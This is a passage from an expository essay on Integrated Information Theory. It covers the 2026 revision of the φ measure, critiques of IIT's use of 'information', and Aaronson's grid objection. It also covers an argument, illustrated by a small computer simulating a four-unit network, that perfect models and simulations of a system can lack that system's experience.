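where e is the effect that the system specifies. The cause side uses p(c|s) in the same way. Intrinsic information is now the smaller of differentiation and specification, and φ can't be higher than the intrinsic information on either side.

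When an effect is certain, p(e|s) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Under the revised measure, the swapping pair's φ therefore falls from 2 ibits to 0, and the pair is no longer a complex. The same happens to any fully deterministic system at the grain at which it is deterministic. Version 4.0 used three such systems, all coin counters, to show that functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience, and each now has a φ of 0 as a three-unit system. Noisy versions may well still illustrate the point, but someone would have to redo the calculations.

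A little unreliability brings the pair back. The table applies the revised formulas to a swapping pair whose units sometimes copy each other wrongly.

| Chance that each unit copies correctly | Differentiation (ibits) | Specification (ibits) | Revised φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 77.2% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In this example the specification column also gives φ under version 4.0. The old measure rises with reliability up to 100%, while the revised one peaks at about 77% reliability. Mayner and colleagues found a similar peak for the single self-copying unit, which reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits when it keeps its state 74.4% of the time.

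The revision doesn't require physics itself to be random. One large-scale state can correspond to many arrangements of smaller parts, and those arrangements can lead to different large-scale outcomes. A group of neurons can therefore have alternatives at its own grain even if its parts behave almost deterministically.

The revised measure can also change the grain (the size of unit) at which φ is highest. One earlier example had two units that each came on reliably only when both had been on, with an error rate of 5%. Under the old measure, treating the two as one larger unit gave a higher φ than treating them separately. Under the new measure, the larger unit has the higher φ only when the error rate is above 9.6%, so at 5% the separate units have the higher φ. Since IIT holds that only the grain with the highest φ determines what a conscious system is, the choice of formula determines what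 counts as one of the system's units.

Mayner and colleagues say that their main motivation for this change was conceptual. No experiment prompted it, though both versions come with a supporting account of the brain. Version 4.0 favours units that interact with little noise, and its paper cites evidence that neurons interact almost deterministically under controlled conditions. The 2026 paper cites evidence that brains operate somewhere between rigid order and randomness. These observations may be compatible, since they can concern different grains, but neither paper uses them to decide between the formulas.

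The revision also weakens version 4.0's claim that its measure is the only one that satisfies the theory's postulates. The uniqueness result concerns how to measure the difference between two probability distributions. The 2026 paper keeps this method and applies it to a second pair of distributions, so the result never settled which distributions to compare.

The new version, too, treats interventions awkwardly. Its argument for differentiation dismisses alternatives that exist only because an experimenter could set the system to another state, but the version still uses those interventions to calculate the chance level for specification. Someone persuaded by the argument about the self-copying unit could reasonably ask why interventions should count for specification.

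### Does it deserve the name "information"?

Lombardi and López examined the word "information" in version 3.0 of the theory, which used different formulas but also based them on interventions. They list three common ways of understanding Shannon's information: as something that provides knowledge, as something physical that a signal carries from place to place, and as a purely mathematical notion that belongs to probability theory. None of the three suits IIT. Information as knowledge would depend on what an observer knows, but in IIT it must be an objective feature of a brain. IIT also doesn't specify how one element must influence another, so no signal has to travel between them. And if information were purely mathematical, accidental correlations would count.

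Lombardi and López propose that information in IIT depends on causal links, and that we identify a causal link by whether changing one thing changes another. Intervention therefore explains causation, and causation explains information. This order matters because "Integrated Information Theory 3.0" describes integrated information and causation as the same thing. Lombardi and López think we shouldn't take this literally. If we did, they argue, one of the words would be superfluous, and they wonder why the theory wouldn't then be called "integrated causation theory".

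That name would arguably fit version 4.0 better than the real one. Every quantity in the formulas is a probability under intervention, and replacing "intrinsic information" with "specific causal constraint" throughout would not change any result. Lombardi and López's reading works well for a transmission, in which someone changes a source in order to change a destination, and for the connection from A to B. But the pair's 2 ibits describe how the state of the whole pair constrains its own next state, so there is no separate source or destination.

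Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, complain that the meaning of "information" has changed from version to version of the theory, and that version 4.0 never defines the word on its own. They also suspect that the theory is circular, because it explains integrated information by comparing the information in a whole with the information in its parts. The formulas are not circular. Intrinsic information is calculated from the transition probabilities alone, and φ from the same probabilities before and after a cut, so neither definition presupposes the other.

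Lopez and Montemayor's main objection is about experience. If you stood in front of a tiger, you could see how its paws were placed and how red its coat was, while a tiger in a dream may be vague in both respects. They say that perception is more informative than dreaming because it connects you with your surroundings. They think that the false precision of dreams should lower the intrinsic information, and they doubt that a purely internal measure can explain the difference. In their view, IIT needs an account of attention, which selects what reaches the conscious part of the brain from outside.

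The formula doesn't refer to accuracy, though, so a dream doesn't lower the result by being false. Under IIT, the difference in detail would lie in the cause-effect structure, which can vary enormously between systems of the same size. For example, the six-unit copying ring has a Φ of 7.65 ibits, while another six-unit network in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, with richer connections, has 11,452. Lopez and Montemayor anticipate this kind of reply, but say that such differences in structure would be hard to explain without mentioning input from the environment. Under IIT, the tiger can cause your brain to enter a particular state, but it isn't part of what the measure describes.

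The objection does show that intrinsic information isn't informative in the sense that a newspaper or a good look at a tiger is. The name has some mathematical justification, since Shannon's mutual information averages the logarithm of the same ratio that intrinsic information uses. But the swapping pair's 2 ibits mean only that its present state makes one next state and one previous state four times as probable as chance would, not that the pair has learned or recorded anything, even about itself.

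## The argument step by step

Five premises lead to the conclusion that a perfect model can lack the experience of its target system (the system it models). Each premise appears in some form in IIT's texts.

1. An experience exists for the subject who has it, not for an observer.
2. Whatever accounts for the experience physically must therefore lie within the subject's own substrate.
3. A model's information about its target system is a relation between the two, however accurate the model is.
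4. A model's intrinsic information depends on how the model's own parts act on one another, and the model's accuracy does not settle that.
5. An experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

Therefore an accurate model need not have its target system's experience.

The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. If a model's accuracy doesn't determine how its parts act on one another, it doesn't determine which cause-effect structure the model has. And if experiences are cause-effect structures, accuracy also doesn't determine what, if anything, the model experiences. The first two premises are IIT's reasons for looking inside the substrate. The third is a reply to the view that good enough information about a mind would amount to having that mind.

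### From the subject to the substrate

Tononi and Boly support the first premise by asking you to imagine an experience that exists for somebody else. You then simply imagine that person's experience, which exists for them. They find it inconceivable that an experience could exist for nobody. They add that "for itself" doesn't imply a separate self that has the experience. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness*, say that my experience exists from its own perspective, independent of external observers. Functionalists have no reason to object, since they can also accept that a nightmare frightens the sleeper even if nobody is monitoring her brain.

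The second premise relates experience to matter. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) reject the assumption that science can and should account only for objective properties. IIT tries to account for a subjective property in objective terms, and it translates "exists for itself" into physical terms as "has causes and effects within itself".

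Tononi and Boly argue for this using the example of a dream. Suppose you dream of a friend's face while a scientist records every neuron in your brain. Your eyes are closed and you aren't moving, so no stimulus or action can explain why the pattern of firing means a face. To explain it, Tononi and Boly use only the neurons, their connections and their states over about 30 milliseconds. They exclude the scientist's codebook, because you don't have it, and the history that gave your brain its connections, because that history is over.

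The dream does show that an observer's codebook can't be what gives you the experience. It doesn't show that cause-effect power, as IIT defines it, is the internal property that matters. A functionalist can say that your sleeping brain is also carrying out a computation, and that this computation is as much inside your head as the neurons are. Tononi and Boly reply that a computational account would have to say which neurons carry the code, at what grain, and how the brain reads it. That is a fair question for someone who thinks of the brain as storing messages. It has less force against a functionalist who thinks a state gets its meaning from what it leads to, since no part of the brain then has to read anything. (Critics also doubt that IIT's own measure is free of an observer's choices, which would undermine the second premise from the other side.)

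### Accuracy and wiring

Information about something is a relation, and in Shannon's theory the relation is symmetrical. The swapping pair carries as much information about the register that logs it as the register carries about the pair. Carrying this information does not give the pair the register's physical make-up.

But two things can also stand in this relation because they are alike inside. A physical duplicate of your brain is a perfect model of it, and according to IIT the duplicate has your experience. So the third premise can't show by itself that accurate models lack experience. The argument also needs the fourth premise, that a model can be perfectly accurate and still work differently inside.

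The swapping pair also provides a small example of this. We can model A and B with two other units, C and D, using a fixed code: C is on when A and B differ, and D is on when A is on. C keeps its state, because swapping A and B doesn't change whether they differ. D keeps its state if C is off and flips if C is on.

| A and B now | A and B next | C and D now | C and D next |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off |
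| on, on | on, on | off, on | off, on |
| on, off | off, on | on, on | on, off |
| off, on | on, off | on, off | on, on |

The model is a perfect running simulation, since someone who knows the code can start it in any state and read off what A and B will do at every later step. But A and B act on each other, while C acts on D without D acting on C. Under version 4.0 of the theory, both devices specify 2 ibits about their next state, but φ is 2 ibits for A and B and zero for the model, because a cut from D to C removes nothing. C and D therefore don't form one complex.

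Under the 2026 revision, the noiseless pair also has a φ of zero, so φ no longer distinguishes the two devices. The example still shows that two different wirings can produce the same sequence of states under a fixed code. Findlay and colleagues make a much stronger case with their calculation for a small computer that simulates four units.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of IIT's best-known critics, accepts the general point. In the comments under his 2014 blog post *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he notes that a system with low Φ could perfectly simulate any system with high Φ. The simulator could consist of two giant components with only a weak link between them, like a brain after surgeons have cut the connection between its halves. Aaronson counts this against IIT, because under the theory one system would be conscious and the other not, even though they behaved identically and differed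 only in Φ. IIT's supporters accept that consequence.

### A complete description of an experience

The argument is hardest to make when the model is a written list of the target system's entire cause-effect structure. If an experience is identical to such a structure, the list completely describes the experience itself.

For the swapping pair, version 4.0 lists only two distinctions, the overlap of each with itself, and their φ values. The list for a brain would be too long to write down. Tononi and Boly put the upper limit for a complex of just 1,024 on/off units at 2^1024 − 1 distinctions, a number with more than 300 digits, and there would be far more relations. In principle, a much shorter text would be enough, because a reader could calculate the structure from each unit's present state and the rule it follows. Tononi and Boly describe a set of units as a "folded" summary of the structure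 it specifies.

According to IIT, a full list for your present experience would not have that experience, because the ink marks don't act on one another in the way they describe. In the list for the swapping pair, the ink that stands for A has no effect on the ink that stands for B.

Tononi summed this up in *Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2008) by saying that being is not describing. He was answering a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts had left something out. Tononi replied that consciousness is a way of being rather than a way of knowing, and compared Mary's knowledge to a full understanding of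 nuclear fission, which releases no energy. Mary had a complete description of an experience that her own brain had never had.

This explains why Mary's knowledge didn't give her the experience of red. It may not explain why she couldn't work out beforehand what red would be like, which is what troubled Jackson. We don't expect a description of fission to release energy, but we might well expect to learn from a complete description of an experience what it is like. Tononi's argument about perfect models, though, needs only the first point.

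Functionalists can agree with him about that. Reading about colour vision is a different computation from seeing colours, so they wouldn't expect Mary's studies to give her the experience, or a sheet of paper to have it. A running simulation is a harder case because it goes through the steps that the paper only describes.

### Doing, predicting and causing

Tononi and Boly argue that running a simulation of a brain doesn't reproduce the brain's experience, because "being is not doing". On their view, an experience is a structure, so it can't be a function or a computation. The structure exists here and now, not as a process that unfolds over time. If they are right, a simulation that takes a computer through the same order of states as a brain reproduces what the brain does, but not the structure that is its experience.

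Tononi and Boly defend the separation of being from doing with an example from vision. A person watches a stream of colourful splatters, with no task to perform and no need to remember any of them. At every moment the person sees a great many spots, each with its own hue, location and distance from the others. Yet Tononi and Boly say that hardly anything functionally relevant is happening.

That seems true only if "functionally" refers to tasks. Your visual system has to do a lot of computing to keep thousands of spots apart and in their places, and you could answer many questions about the display. The example separates experience from useful activity, but a functionalist who identifies experience with the brain's computation can accept that and still think a simulation would see the splatters.

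A model can also predict a system's states without causing them. In the model built from C and D, an observer who sees D flip can infer that A has flipped. But A flipped because it copied B, and it would have flipped without the model. For Tononi and Boly, a system's cause-effect power consists of facts of the form "doing this produces that". An accurate prediction shows that the model's states correspond to the target system's states, but not what produces what inside the model.

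Tononi and Boly take this further in their account of free will. They argue that only what exists can cause anything and that only conscious entities genuinely exist, so you, not your neurons, cause your actions. Someone with a perfect model of your neurons could presumably still predict every action you took, so the facts that best predict an action would not include its cause. This is a much bolder claim than the argument about perfect models needs, and it depends on IIT's metaphysics. The argument about perfect models requires only that a model can predict a system without sharing its causes.

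The modest point has a limit too. A running simulation includes the physical computer that produces the predictions, and the computer's parts do cause one another's states. Functionalists can therefore reply that the simulation has its own causal organisation, which may be the right one for experience.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The five premises support the weak conclusion that accuracy is not sufficient for a model to have its target system's experience. IIT's proponents usually make a stronger claim. Tononi and Koch say that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. Tononi and Boly say that IIT's postulates already prove that present-day computers would not be phenomenally equivalent to us even if they were functionally equivalent.

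The weak conclusion allows some perfect models to have the experience, such as a circuit with the same causal wiring as your brain. The five premises also don't rule out a conventional computer having the right wiring by coincidence. An accurate model may or may not have the right wiring.

To reach the strong conclusion, someone also has to find the complexes in the machine's hardware and work out the structure of each one. To deny the computer *your* experience, she has to show that none of its complexes has a structure like yours. To conclude that it experiences next to nothing, she has to show that every complex in it is small or poorly structured, whatever program is running. Studying the program can't replace this analysis because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly says, IIT requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. A result for ordinary processors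 also wouldn't apply to a chip whose circuits physically copied the wiring of a brain.

A functionalist can accept more of the argument than one might expect:

- **An experience exists for its subject.** She can accept this as it stands.
- **What accounts for it lies within the substrate.** She can accept this if it includes the computation that the substrate performs.
- **Information about a target system is a relation.** She can accept this too, since she doesn't think that a mind consists in a correlation with some other mind.
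- **Accuracy doesn't settle a model's wiring.** Functionalists have long said that very different devices can perform the same computation.
- **An experience is a cause-effect structure.** This she has to reject, because it makes experience depend on differences in wiring that make no difference to the computation.

So she will accept the weak conclusion for a written list or a recording but reject it for a sufficiently detailed running simulation. Her disagreement with IIT is ultimately about whether experiences are identical to structures.

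### Would a simple grid be conscious?

Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the post that began his 2014 exchange with Tononi, attacks that identity. He thinks that a theory of consciousness should at least agree with common sense in the clear cases, such as that people are conscious and DVD players are not. He then describes a simple device with an enormous Φ. (He uses an early version of Φ, which was closer to today's φ.)

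The device takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the polynomial's values at several points. In a tiny version with two numbers, a and b, the outputs could be a + b and a + 2b, each reduced to its remainder after division by 5. If b stays fixed and a varies at random, the second output takes all five possible values equally often, and the first output does the same if a stays fixed and b varies at random. The influence in each direction is therefore log₂5, or about 2.32 bits, the maximum for a number with five possible values.

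With longer lists too, each side of the device depends on the other as much as possible, however the device is divided in two. Because all the divisions tie, the early formula gave no definite answer, so Aaronson altered the device slightly, and its Φ came out at half its total information content. With about 10^14 numbers in the list, he says, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. Yet the device does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Engineers use much the same calculation to correct errors on CDs and DVDs.

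Aaronson uses networks known as expander graphs to answer the expected objection that a physical circuit can't connect everything to everything. Each logic gate in these networks can have as few as three connections, and information still spreads so well that Φ should be very large. He concludes that a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness.

Tononi accepted the consequence. In a reply that Aaronson quotes and summarises in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he went further and affirmed that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. (A two-input XOR gate is on when exactly one of its inputs is on.) By Aaronson's estimate, Φ for such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, while for a single line of gates it stays tiny. This is because cutting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates in half severs about 1,000 connections, while cutting a line of a million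 gates severs only one.

Tononi first defended IIT by arguing that science often overturns common sense, as Copernicus did about the Sun. Aaronson replied that clear cases help to fix what a word means. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would throw out the thermometer, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He is also more certain that his toaster isn't conscious than he is of any of IIT's postulates.

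Tononi also pointed out that people stay conscious without a cerebellum, which he argued IIT can explain because the cerebellum's modules lack lateral connections. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. If we can't use intuition to rule out a conscious grid, we can't use it to rule out a conscious cerebellum either, so IIT shouldn't get credit for saying that the grid is conscious and the cerebellum isn't.

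One of Aaronson's readers answered that IIT predicts which parts of the brain support the consciousness a person can report, and that the effects of surgery test this prediction whether or not something else in the person's head has hidden experiences. This answer seems right, though Aaronson wasn't persuaded. Even if it is right, the evidence shows where experience is located in a person who can report it, not whether a grid that can't report anything has an experience.

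Finally, Tononi tried to make a conscious grid easier to imagine. When you stare at a blank wall, you see countless locations at once, with their relative positions and distances. He argued that something physical must specify those relations, and that a grid is the kind of thing that could. Aaronson objected that looking at a rope also reveals a structure of points and positions, yet under IIT a line of gates isn't conscious. He joked that one can smell a rose without the rose smelling anything. In a later post, Aaronson accepted that Tononi would never infer that a thing is conscious from somebody's rich experience of it, but complained that Tononi relied on intuitions in some places and dismissed them in others.

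It is also unclear what it would mean for a grid to be *more* conscious than a person. One response in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that it can't mean having more experiences or louder ones. Tononi and Boly would have to answer that the grid's experience has more structure, since they think that even the experience of an empty, dark expanse contains an immense number of spots and relations. The grid would have something like an experience of bare space, with no thoughts and presumably no pain. This makes the claim less absurd than it first sounds, but it also gives "more conscious" a rather different meaning from the usual one.

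Under the 2026 revision, a grid of perfectly reliable gates now has a φ of zero at the level of its gates. This doesn't obviously answer Aaronson's objection, because the new formula doesn't seem to stop a large grid of slightly unreliable gates from having a high φ. Tononi and Boly also still name regular lattices of densely connected units among the best candidates for a large complex.

Aaronson uses the grids to argue that a rich cause-effect structure is not *sufficient* for experience. The argument about perfect models needs only the other half of the identity, that a particular structure is *necessary* for a particular experience. If experience also required something else, such as intelligence or a body, a model with the wrong structure would still lack the target system's experience. In his first post, Aaronson allowed that a high Φ might be one necessary condition among many.

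However, IIT can't fall back so easily on the claim that a certain structure is necessary for your experience. Its proponents make that claim because they think the structure *is* your experience. If the grid has a rich structure and no experience, the identity is false, and they would need another reason to think the structure is necessary. Aaronson doubts that it is, because a perfect model of a conscious system could have low Φ and still behave exactly as the system does.

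## The worked case of a small computer that simulates a four-unit network

Aaronson remarked that a system with low Φ could perfectly simulate one with high Φ. Findlay and colleagues worked out an example in detail in a paper released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. They took a small network that is a single complex under version 4.0 of IIT, designed a computer that simulates it without error, and compared the complexes in the two systems. Both are idealised circuits of on/off units.

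### How the computer reproduces the network

The target network has four units, P, Q, R and S. It is deterministic, so each of its sixteen possible states has exactly one successor, and every entry in its transition probability matrix is zero or one.

The computer described in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) is laid out much like an ordinary computer, in which memory holds both the program and the data. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the present state with the table to get the next state. Buffers hold that next state until a clock lets the data registers load it.

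A scaled-down version could simulate the swapping pair, A and B. Its memory would hold four entries, one for each state of the pair. If A′ is on and B′ is off, they select the entry "off, on", which the multiplexer passes to the buffers. At the next clock tick, A′ goes off, B′ comes on, and the cycle starts again. To simulate a pair in which each unit copies itself, a programmer would change the entries in memory but not the circuit.

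In the real pair, A goes off because B was off, whereas in the scaled-down computer, A′ goes off because the selected entry contains an "off". B′ helps select that entry, so it still affects A′, but only through circuitry that the whole machine shares.

### What "functional equivalence" means here

Findlay and colleagues' computer takes eight updates to simulate one transition of the network, and its data registers stay the same in the meantime. The mapping between the two systems therefore pairs P with P′, Q with Q′ and so on, and counts eight updates of the computer as one step of the network. Under this mapping, the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

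This is a stronger equivalence than similar outward behaviour, because the computer tracks the states of all four units in the network. The computer is a perfect model of the network, so a user can set its registers to any of the sixteen states and read off what the network would do next. If she picks the starting state at random, the registers carry 4 bits of information about it, the maximum possible.

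The equivalence doesn't cover what the clock, the buffers and the program registers do between transitions. A computer with the same general layout could run a program that works out the next state of each simulated unit in turn, instead of looking up each transition in a stored table. A functionalist would therefore do little to answer the case by objecting that a table lookup isn't the same computation as four units acting on one another.

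### One complex and 24 fragments

Marshall and colleagues report these results for the two systems, with individual gates as the units:

| | PQRS | Computer simulating PQRS |
|---|---|---|
| φ of the whole system | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | One, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Cause-effect structure | Many distinctions and relations | Few distinctions and relations in each complex |
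| Φ | High for a system of this size | No more than 6 in each complex |

The computer breaks up in this way whatever state it is in.

The clock helps to explain why the whole computer has a φ of zero. An ordinary clock affects when the registers change, but nothing in the registers makes it tick faster or slower. A one-way cut from the other parts to the clock therefore removes nothing. Since φ depends on the least damaging cut, this cut is enough to make it zero. Influence also runs only one way between the swapping pair and the register that logs it, so the register isn't part of the pair's complex.

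Leaving out the clock doesn't produce a large complex either. The rest of the machine contains a loop, since the data registers affect the buffers through the multiplexer and the buffers affect the data registers. But Marshall and colleagues point out that such computers have bottlenecks, central components through which most influences pass. Cutting the machine at a bottleneck can separate two large parts while severing few working connections. The loop is also interrupted most of the time. IIT examines one update at a time and holds everything outside the candidate system, including the clock, in its current state, so the buffers have no influence on the registers while the clock is keeping the registers from changing.

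The exclusion rule then favours small sets of units whose φ is higher than that of the larger sets containing them. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) mentions the memory registers and the clock as parts of the computer with φ above zero, and describes the whole machine as an aggregate of "dust".

### Other programs and larger machines

PQRS might have been an unusually favourable target, but Findlay and colleagues also simulated a second network, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit in a row comes on if it or its right-hand neighbour was on, unless the unit and both its neighbours were on. Rule 110 is well known in computer science because an unlimited row of such units can carry out any computation.

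PQRS and WXYZ have very different cause-effect structures, but the structures of the computer's fragments hardly changed when it switched from simulating one to the other. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because systems with the same function can have different structures, and a computer can take on a different function while its structures stay much the same. Tononi and colleagues go slightly further and say the fragments' structures would be *the same* whichever system the computer simulated. "Much the same" seems safer, since a new program puts different values in the memory, and under IIT a cause-effect structure depends on the current state as well as the wiring.

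The second half of this result supports the denial of experience to simulations more strongly than the first. If changing the program had changed the computer's structures to resemble each new target, a functionalist could have claimed that the computer contained a rough copy of the target's experience. Instead, the structures depend on the hardware and stay largely the same whatever the computer simulates.

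Designers can extend the computer to simulate larger systems, and in principle any system to any precision. Marshall and colleagues argue that the features that break up the small machine persist at every size, so a larger one would still have only simple structures. This is plausible for a machine that grows by adding memory and longer programs, because the new parts would connect to the old ones in the same way. But the argument is based on the design, not on a calculation for any commercial processor. Barrett and colleagues' remark that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system applies to computers as well as brains.

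### Could the simulated network be a system within the computer?

In the results so far, each gate is a unit and each update is a step. But IIT also applies to larger units, called macro units, which are made of several smaller ones and may change only once in several updates. At this coarser grain, the simulation looks much more like its target.

Suppose someone looks only at the four data registers, and only once every eight updates. Whenever she sets them to one of their sixteen states, she finds them eight updates later in the state that PQRS would have entered next. The registers and PQRS therefore have identical transition probability matrices. If IIT accepted the four registers as units, the computer would contain the cause-effect structure of PQRS and might have that network's experience.

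*Intrinsic units* (2024), by Marshall, Mayner, Albantakis and Tononi, sets out the rules for what can be a unit. A macro unit must satisfy IIT's postulates in a slightly relaxed form. Tononi and colleagues say it must be "maximally irreducible within", which roughly means that no grouping of its parts can have a higher φ than the unit. A unit need not have a higher φ than the larger complex it belongs to, because otherwise no complex could have units. Marshall and colleagues explain that the rule prevents a theorist from constructing something with irreducible causal power out of components that have none.

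In the simulated network, P′ can affect Q′ only through the multiplexer and the buffers. If these count as background, IIT holds them in their current state, and P′ no longer affects Q′. They therefore have to belong to the units. But all four registers share the multiplexer, and units can't overlap. If P′ included all the shared circuitry, it would contain the machinery through which Q′ affects R′, and it would no longer correspond to P. Including the clock in P′ would also make it reducible, for the same reason that the whole computer is.

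Marshall and colleagues report that the computer fails to reproduce the target's structure at coarser grains too, because the groups that qualify as units don't match the parts that carry out the function, and the bottlenecks still prevent the computer from forming a complex with high Φ.

So the result depends heavily on IIT's rules for units. If a theorist could choose the four registers and ignore how they influence one another, she could find the target's whole transition matrix in the computer. The rules fit IIT's postulates, and they weren't devised only for computers, since they also apply to groups of neurons, but a functionalist has no independent reason to accept them.

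### The same dynamics without the extra machinery

The computer differs from PQRS in size and speed as well as in wiring, so its extra parts and slower updates might explain the difference in structure. *Causal Composition* (2019), an earlier paper by Albantakis and Tononi, avoids this complication by comparing small systems with reversible dynamics, in which each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. The systems cycled through all their possible states and had equivalent global dynamics, but they differed in causal composition, the way their subsets specify causes and effects over one another. Even a system and its time-reversed counterpart could differ.

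The three coin counters in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, each with three units, illustrate how large such differences can be. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits, nearly six times the 3.64 ibits of another. In the third, unit A affects B and C but isn't affected by them, so the whole counter isn't a complex and splits into two smaller complexes.

The counters rule out size and speed as the explanation. They are less useful against a functionalist, who can say that any difference in experience between three-unit devices would be too slight for anyone to have intuitions about. Findlay and colleagues' computer is a more relevant comparison to the functionalist because people propose to simulate brains on computers with that kind of design.

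### A different experience or none

Findlay and colleagues conclude that the computer is not phenomenally equivalent to PQRS. According to IIT, every complex has an experience, however slight, so version 4.0 of the theory implies that the computer contains 24 tiny experiences. None of them belongs to the computer as a whole or resembles the experience of PQRS.

Marshall and colleagues write that standard digital computers "do not give rise to consciousness". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than the calculation supports, because the fragments have a low Φ rather than a Φ of zero. Tononi and Koch's phrase "next to nothing" is closer to what the theory implies.

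For a simulation to lack its target's experience, the target must also have a richer structure than the hardware's fragments have. If the computer simulated a single unit that keeps its own state, it might contain the target's experience many times over, because under version 4.0 that unit is a complex, and so is any isolated memory cell that keeps its own state. But this would be a coincidence, since the same cells would have the same structure if the computer were doing something else.

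Aaronson's grids suggest that a conventional machine could include a circuit with a very high Φ, perhaps one for correcting errors, and run a brain simulation elsewhere. IIT would then attribute a substantial experience to the machine, but the experience would have the structure of that circuit, and asking the simulated person how she felt would reveal nothing about it.

### Simulating a brain, and building one

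Findlay and colleagues infer that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without replicating our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". In a neuron-by-neuron simulation, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory that the computer reads and updates. One simulated neuron can affect another only through the circuits that carry out these updates, and the computer would use the same circuits to simulate a storm. Adding detail to the program, such as individual synapses or ion channels, would add more numbers but no direct connections between the simulated neurons.

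Tononi and Koch had reached a similar view in *Consciousness* ten years earlier, though they said only that they "suspect" a computer of this kind would break down into many small complexes. They expected these to exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock, and attributed the breakdown to each element of a digital circuit having few connections going in and out. That can't be the whole explanation, because each gate in Aaronson's expander networks can have as few as three connections and Φ should still be very large. The overall arrangement of the connections matters more. Mayner and colleagues give a better reason when they say that computers are highly modular and typically feed-forward, so influences mostly run in one direction.

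According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it satisfied IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. Such a brain would have a separate physical part for each neuron, and these parts would act on one another directly. It could behave the same way as a simulation on a conventional computer, but according to IIT, their experiences would be very different.

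Engineers already build neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of nervous systems, such as many parts that work in parallel and communicate in brief events. But some neuromorphic chips use one digital circuit to update many neurons in turn, which could bring back the bottleneck. Tononi and colleagues explicitly exclude fully neuromorphic computers and quantum computers from their conclusion about digital computers.

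Marshall and colleagues propose to study a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a target. They say the computer might have hardly any cause-effect structure, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a rich structure that matches the target's function. To tell the last two apart, they would need to measure how much two structures differ regardless of how the units are labeled, and they still plan to develop such a measure. The calculations will also be harder than for the small computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts.

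### Determinism and the 2026 revision

The comparison between PQRS and the computer uses version 4.0's measure of φ. Under the 2026 revision, a system's φ can be above zero only if more than one next state is possible. Each state of PQRS has only one possible successor, so the φ of PQRS as a four-unit system falls to zero.

The computer as a whole still has zero φ, because it can still be cut without removing anything. But its fragments also lose their φ if they are fully deterministic. With individual gates as the units, neither PQRS nor the computer would then contain a complex. The case would no longer show that functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience, because neither system would have any.

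A coarser grain might restore some φ in the computer and in PQRS, so someone would have to repeat the search for both.

In their proposal, Marshall and colleagues already cite a preprint of the revised measure and describe indeterminism as essential, yet they present PQRS, which is deterministic, as a complex with high Φ. They plan to add controlled randomness to both the target and the neuromorphic computer. Functional equivalence would then mean that the two systems go through their states with the same probabilities.

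Adding some noise to PQRS would probably restore the contrast. A little unreliability gives the swapping pair a φ above zero under the revised measure, and could well do the same for PQRS. The computer as a whole would still have a φ of zero, because its clock would still affect the registers without being affected by them, even if it sometimes missed a tick. Noise could give the computer's fragments some φ again, but the same bottlenecks would remain between them.

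The revision also gives IIT a new reason to deny experience to ordinary computers, because their gates are extremely reliable. Suppose a chip has a billion gates and each makes a random error once in 10^15 updates. If the errors are independent, the differentiation of the whole chip on the effect side is only about 0.0000014 ibits, and φ at that grain can't be any higher. The same limit would apply to a silicon brain made of such gates, even if it copied a biological brain's wiring exactly. It could have a high φ under the revised measure only if its parts left more alternatives open at some coarser grain.

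## Whether the theory's information is really independent of an observer

The comparison between PQRS and the computer assumes that each machine has its causes and effects regardless of any observer. If a system needed an observer to supply something before it could have intrinsic information, that information would be extrinsic. There might then be as much reason to attribute it to a perfect model as to the system it models.

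### Searle and the photodiode

Searle thinks information always depends on an observer. He argued this in The New York Review of Books in 2013, first in a review of a book by Koch and then in a reply to a letter from Koch and Tononi. On his view, either information is part of someone's conscious experience, as when a person thinks that Obama is president, or a conscious person attributes it to something that has no experience, such as a computer. He concludes that information can't explain consciousness, because both cases already require it.

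Koch and Tononi agreed with Searle that Shannon's information depends on an observer, but answered that IIT uses a different kind, "differences that make a difference" to a system from its own perspective. Tononi had written in 2008 that even a photodiode, which only distinguishes light from dark, has exactly 1 bit of consciousness. Searle replied that a photodiode knows nothing by itself, and that its states are information only for someone who knows what it does. He said the same of smartphones and protons.

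Searle is right that a photodiode's state means "light" only to someone who uses it that way. But IIT's claim about the swapping pair doesn't depend on what the states mean. If someone turns B off, A goes off one step later, whether or not anyone has a theory about it. Searle can hardly deny such facts, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he wants to explain consciousness by the brain's special causal powers. His objection is stronger against calling IIT's quantity "information" than against the quantity itself.

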